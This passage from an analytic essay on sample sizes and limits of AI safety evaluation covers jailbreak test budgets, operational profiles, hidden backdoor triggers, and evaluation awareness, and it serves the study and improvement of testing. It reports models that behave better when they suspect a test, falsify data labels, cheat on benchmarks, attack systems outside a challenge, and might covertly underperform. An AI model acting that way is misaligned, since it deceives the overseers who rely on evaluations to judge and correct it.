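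The evaluator can treat a whole campaign as one test and fix the attacker's budget. OpenAI does something like this in its multi-turn jailbreak tests, where the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n. Local methods then work for the attacker tested. A new attacker may do far better, though, and the evaluator has no basis for assuming that attacker's success rate is low. The worst-case size is therefore appropriate for a new attacker, at 385 independent campaigns for a margin of five percentage points or 97 for ten.

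OpenAI also drew half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. This gives some evidence about unfamiliar attacks, but running more campaigns cannot cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Users whose tasks differ from the tests

Zhao argues that a language model has no single reliability, because users ask for different things and have different requirements. Zhao bases this on the operational profile, a software engineering term for the task distribution of a particular group of users.

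For example, GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on two reading-comprehension test sets that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used. For someone whose questions resemble the first set 90% of the time and the second set 10%, the failure rate would be 12.7%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 41.2%. Even people who ask the same questions may see different rates if they format them differently. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which reformatting prompts without changing their meaning shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

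Tests designed to find faults are especially poor guides to a user's failure rate. In a study of nine IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

Adding tests from the wrong distribution can make the result more misleading. Suppose a policy fails 1% of the time in tests and 3% of the time in use. After one failure in 100 tests, the 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes the correct answer. After 100 failures in 10,000 tests, it runs from 0.8% to 1.2%, which doesn't. The mean squared error is

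(difference between the two rates)² + p(1 − p)/n,

where p is the rate in tests. Increasing n shrinks only the last term.

An evaluator with separate results for each kind of task can reweight them to match a user's profile. If the profile is unknown, the equal split limits the error for every user, since the error of a weighted average can't exceed the largest error on any one task. For the support agent, 10,000 tests per task give a joint 95% margin of at most 1.2 points for any mix of the three. Under the split by difficulty, the margin for a customer who only makes complaints is about 4.6 points. Neither plan measures the failure rate on requests outside the three tasks.

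### A trigger that tests rarely contain

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies an extreme form of this mismatch, in which a hidden trigger appears in a fraction ε of tests and a larger fraction δ of real use. The trigger changes the policy's failure rate by L. Without it, the policy behaves exactly like a safe one.

With m random tests, there is a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵐ that none contains the trigger. The results then look the same for both policies, although their failure rates in use differ by at least δL. Whatever the evaluator reports, the errors for the two policies must add up to at least δL in these cases. So for one of them the average error is at least

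(δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Srivastava's proof is valid but gives only half of this, because it counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include little snow. Suppose snow appears in 0.01% of test drives and 10% of one owner's trips, and that an unsafe car always fails in snow. After 10,000 drives, the bound on the average error is still 1.8 percentage points. The failure rate in the tests is at most 0.01%, so this would count as an easy instance for an absolute margin if the calculation were based on the test distribution.

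After 30,000 drives the bound falls to 0.25 points, but only because the calculation treats the share of the owner's trips that are snowy as known. If that share could be either 10% or 50%, the same test results fit two failure rates that are 40 points apart. For at least one of those rates, the average error is at least 20 points, however many test drives are run.

Srivastava also gives a bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε) for evaluators who choose each input after seeing earlier results. This bound is wrong as stated. If all real use consists of one input, testing it once reveals whether the policy is unsafe, but the formula still gives a positive error. The bound requires the extra condition that the tests cover almost none of the inputs in real use. With that condition, it agrees with the earlier finding that clever selection can't find failures scattered at random.

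The paper's sample size for evaluators who can inspect the model's internals is also unreliable. It relies on a trigger detector and a correction that is supposed to make the estimates unbiased. But suppose the detector is right 90% of the time, the trigger is present in 10% of inputs, and the policy always fails when the trigger is present and never fails otherwise. The corrected estimate of the failure rate with the trigger then averages 56%, although the true rate is 100%.

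### Models that detect a test

A model can also misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test. In Srivastava's bound, ε is then close to 0 and δ is close to 1, so the error stays near L/2 however many tests the evaluator runs. Running more tests only gives a more accurate measure of how the model behaves when it thinks someone is testing it.

There is good evidence that current models often suspect they are being tested. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour provide little evidence about its alignment, partly because Apollo had so little time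 for testing.

Suppose Astra never falsifies labels when it detects a test. If it detects half of the tests, it falsifies labels in 0.34% of the others, twice the observed 0.17%. If it detects 99% of them, it falsifies labels in 17% of the others. The 95% interval from the 10,000 runs is 0.10% to 0.27% in both cases.

Tests can also overstate the risk. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked systems outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, it may be less dangerous in real use, but the institute doesn't yet know whether it does.

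The most direct way to measure the effect is to change what the model is told about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative, that added one line telling the model it was in a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

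Developers don't always report an effect of this kind. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic found awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

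Making tests resemble real use should reduce the problem. OpenAI ran its deployment simulation on 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks and had Astra redo the last step of each. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original ones.

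Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in this simulation. Leaving out tasks where either model voiced suspicion changed the figure only to about 57%. This suggests that suspicions the models wrote down had little effect on the comparison, but the check can't rule out an effect from suspicions they kept out of their reasoning. OpenAI, quoted in the newsletter Transformer, said that if the model covertly underperformed on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

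Monitoring a random sample of real use after release avoids the simulation. Local sample sizes then work again, provided that the monitor detects failures and signs of monitoring don't change the model's behaviour. But the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### Sample sizes in current system cards

Developers report tests of a new model in a document called a system card. The table gives exact 95% intervals for four results in OpenAI's card, calculated as if every run were independent.

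| Result for Astra | Failures and tests | Rate | 95% interval | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks outside the challenge | 60 of 499 | 12% | 9.3% to 15.2% | 12% |
| Same, with clearer instructions | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% | 71% |
| Falsified labels | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% | 24% |
| Serious flags on coding tasks | 34 of 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.043% to 0.088% | 17% |

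The last two results are about as precise as the 19% that the support company planned for. Apollo's sample sizes also look like a split by difficulty, with 100 runs for a model that failed often and 10,000 for one that rarely did. But all 10,000 runs used the same simulated research task, so the interval doesn't show how often Astra would falsify data in other settings. The coding tasks may cluster by employee or project, which would make their interval too narrow.

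OpenAI's card gives the number of tests for some results and 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests. Its chapters on safety, robustness and alignment don't explain how OpenAI chose any of the sample sizes. The card warns that many of its tests consist of deliberately difficult cases, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. In Zhao's terms, these are tests for finding faults, so a sample size calculated to estimate a user's failure rate wouldn't suit them.

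One card can't show how often developers explain their sample sizes, but summaries for a wider audience can leave out even the basic figures. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a slightly lower election-integrity result as "within the margin of error" but doesn't give the margin. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that in one evaluation GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time, but doesn't give the number of tests. By the rule of three, the upper limit on Astra's rate would be 3% after 100 independent tests but 0.03% after 10,000.
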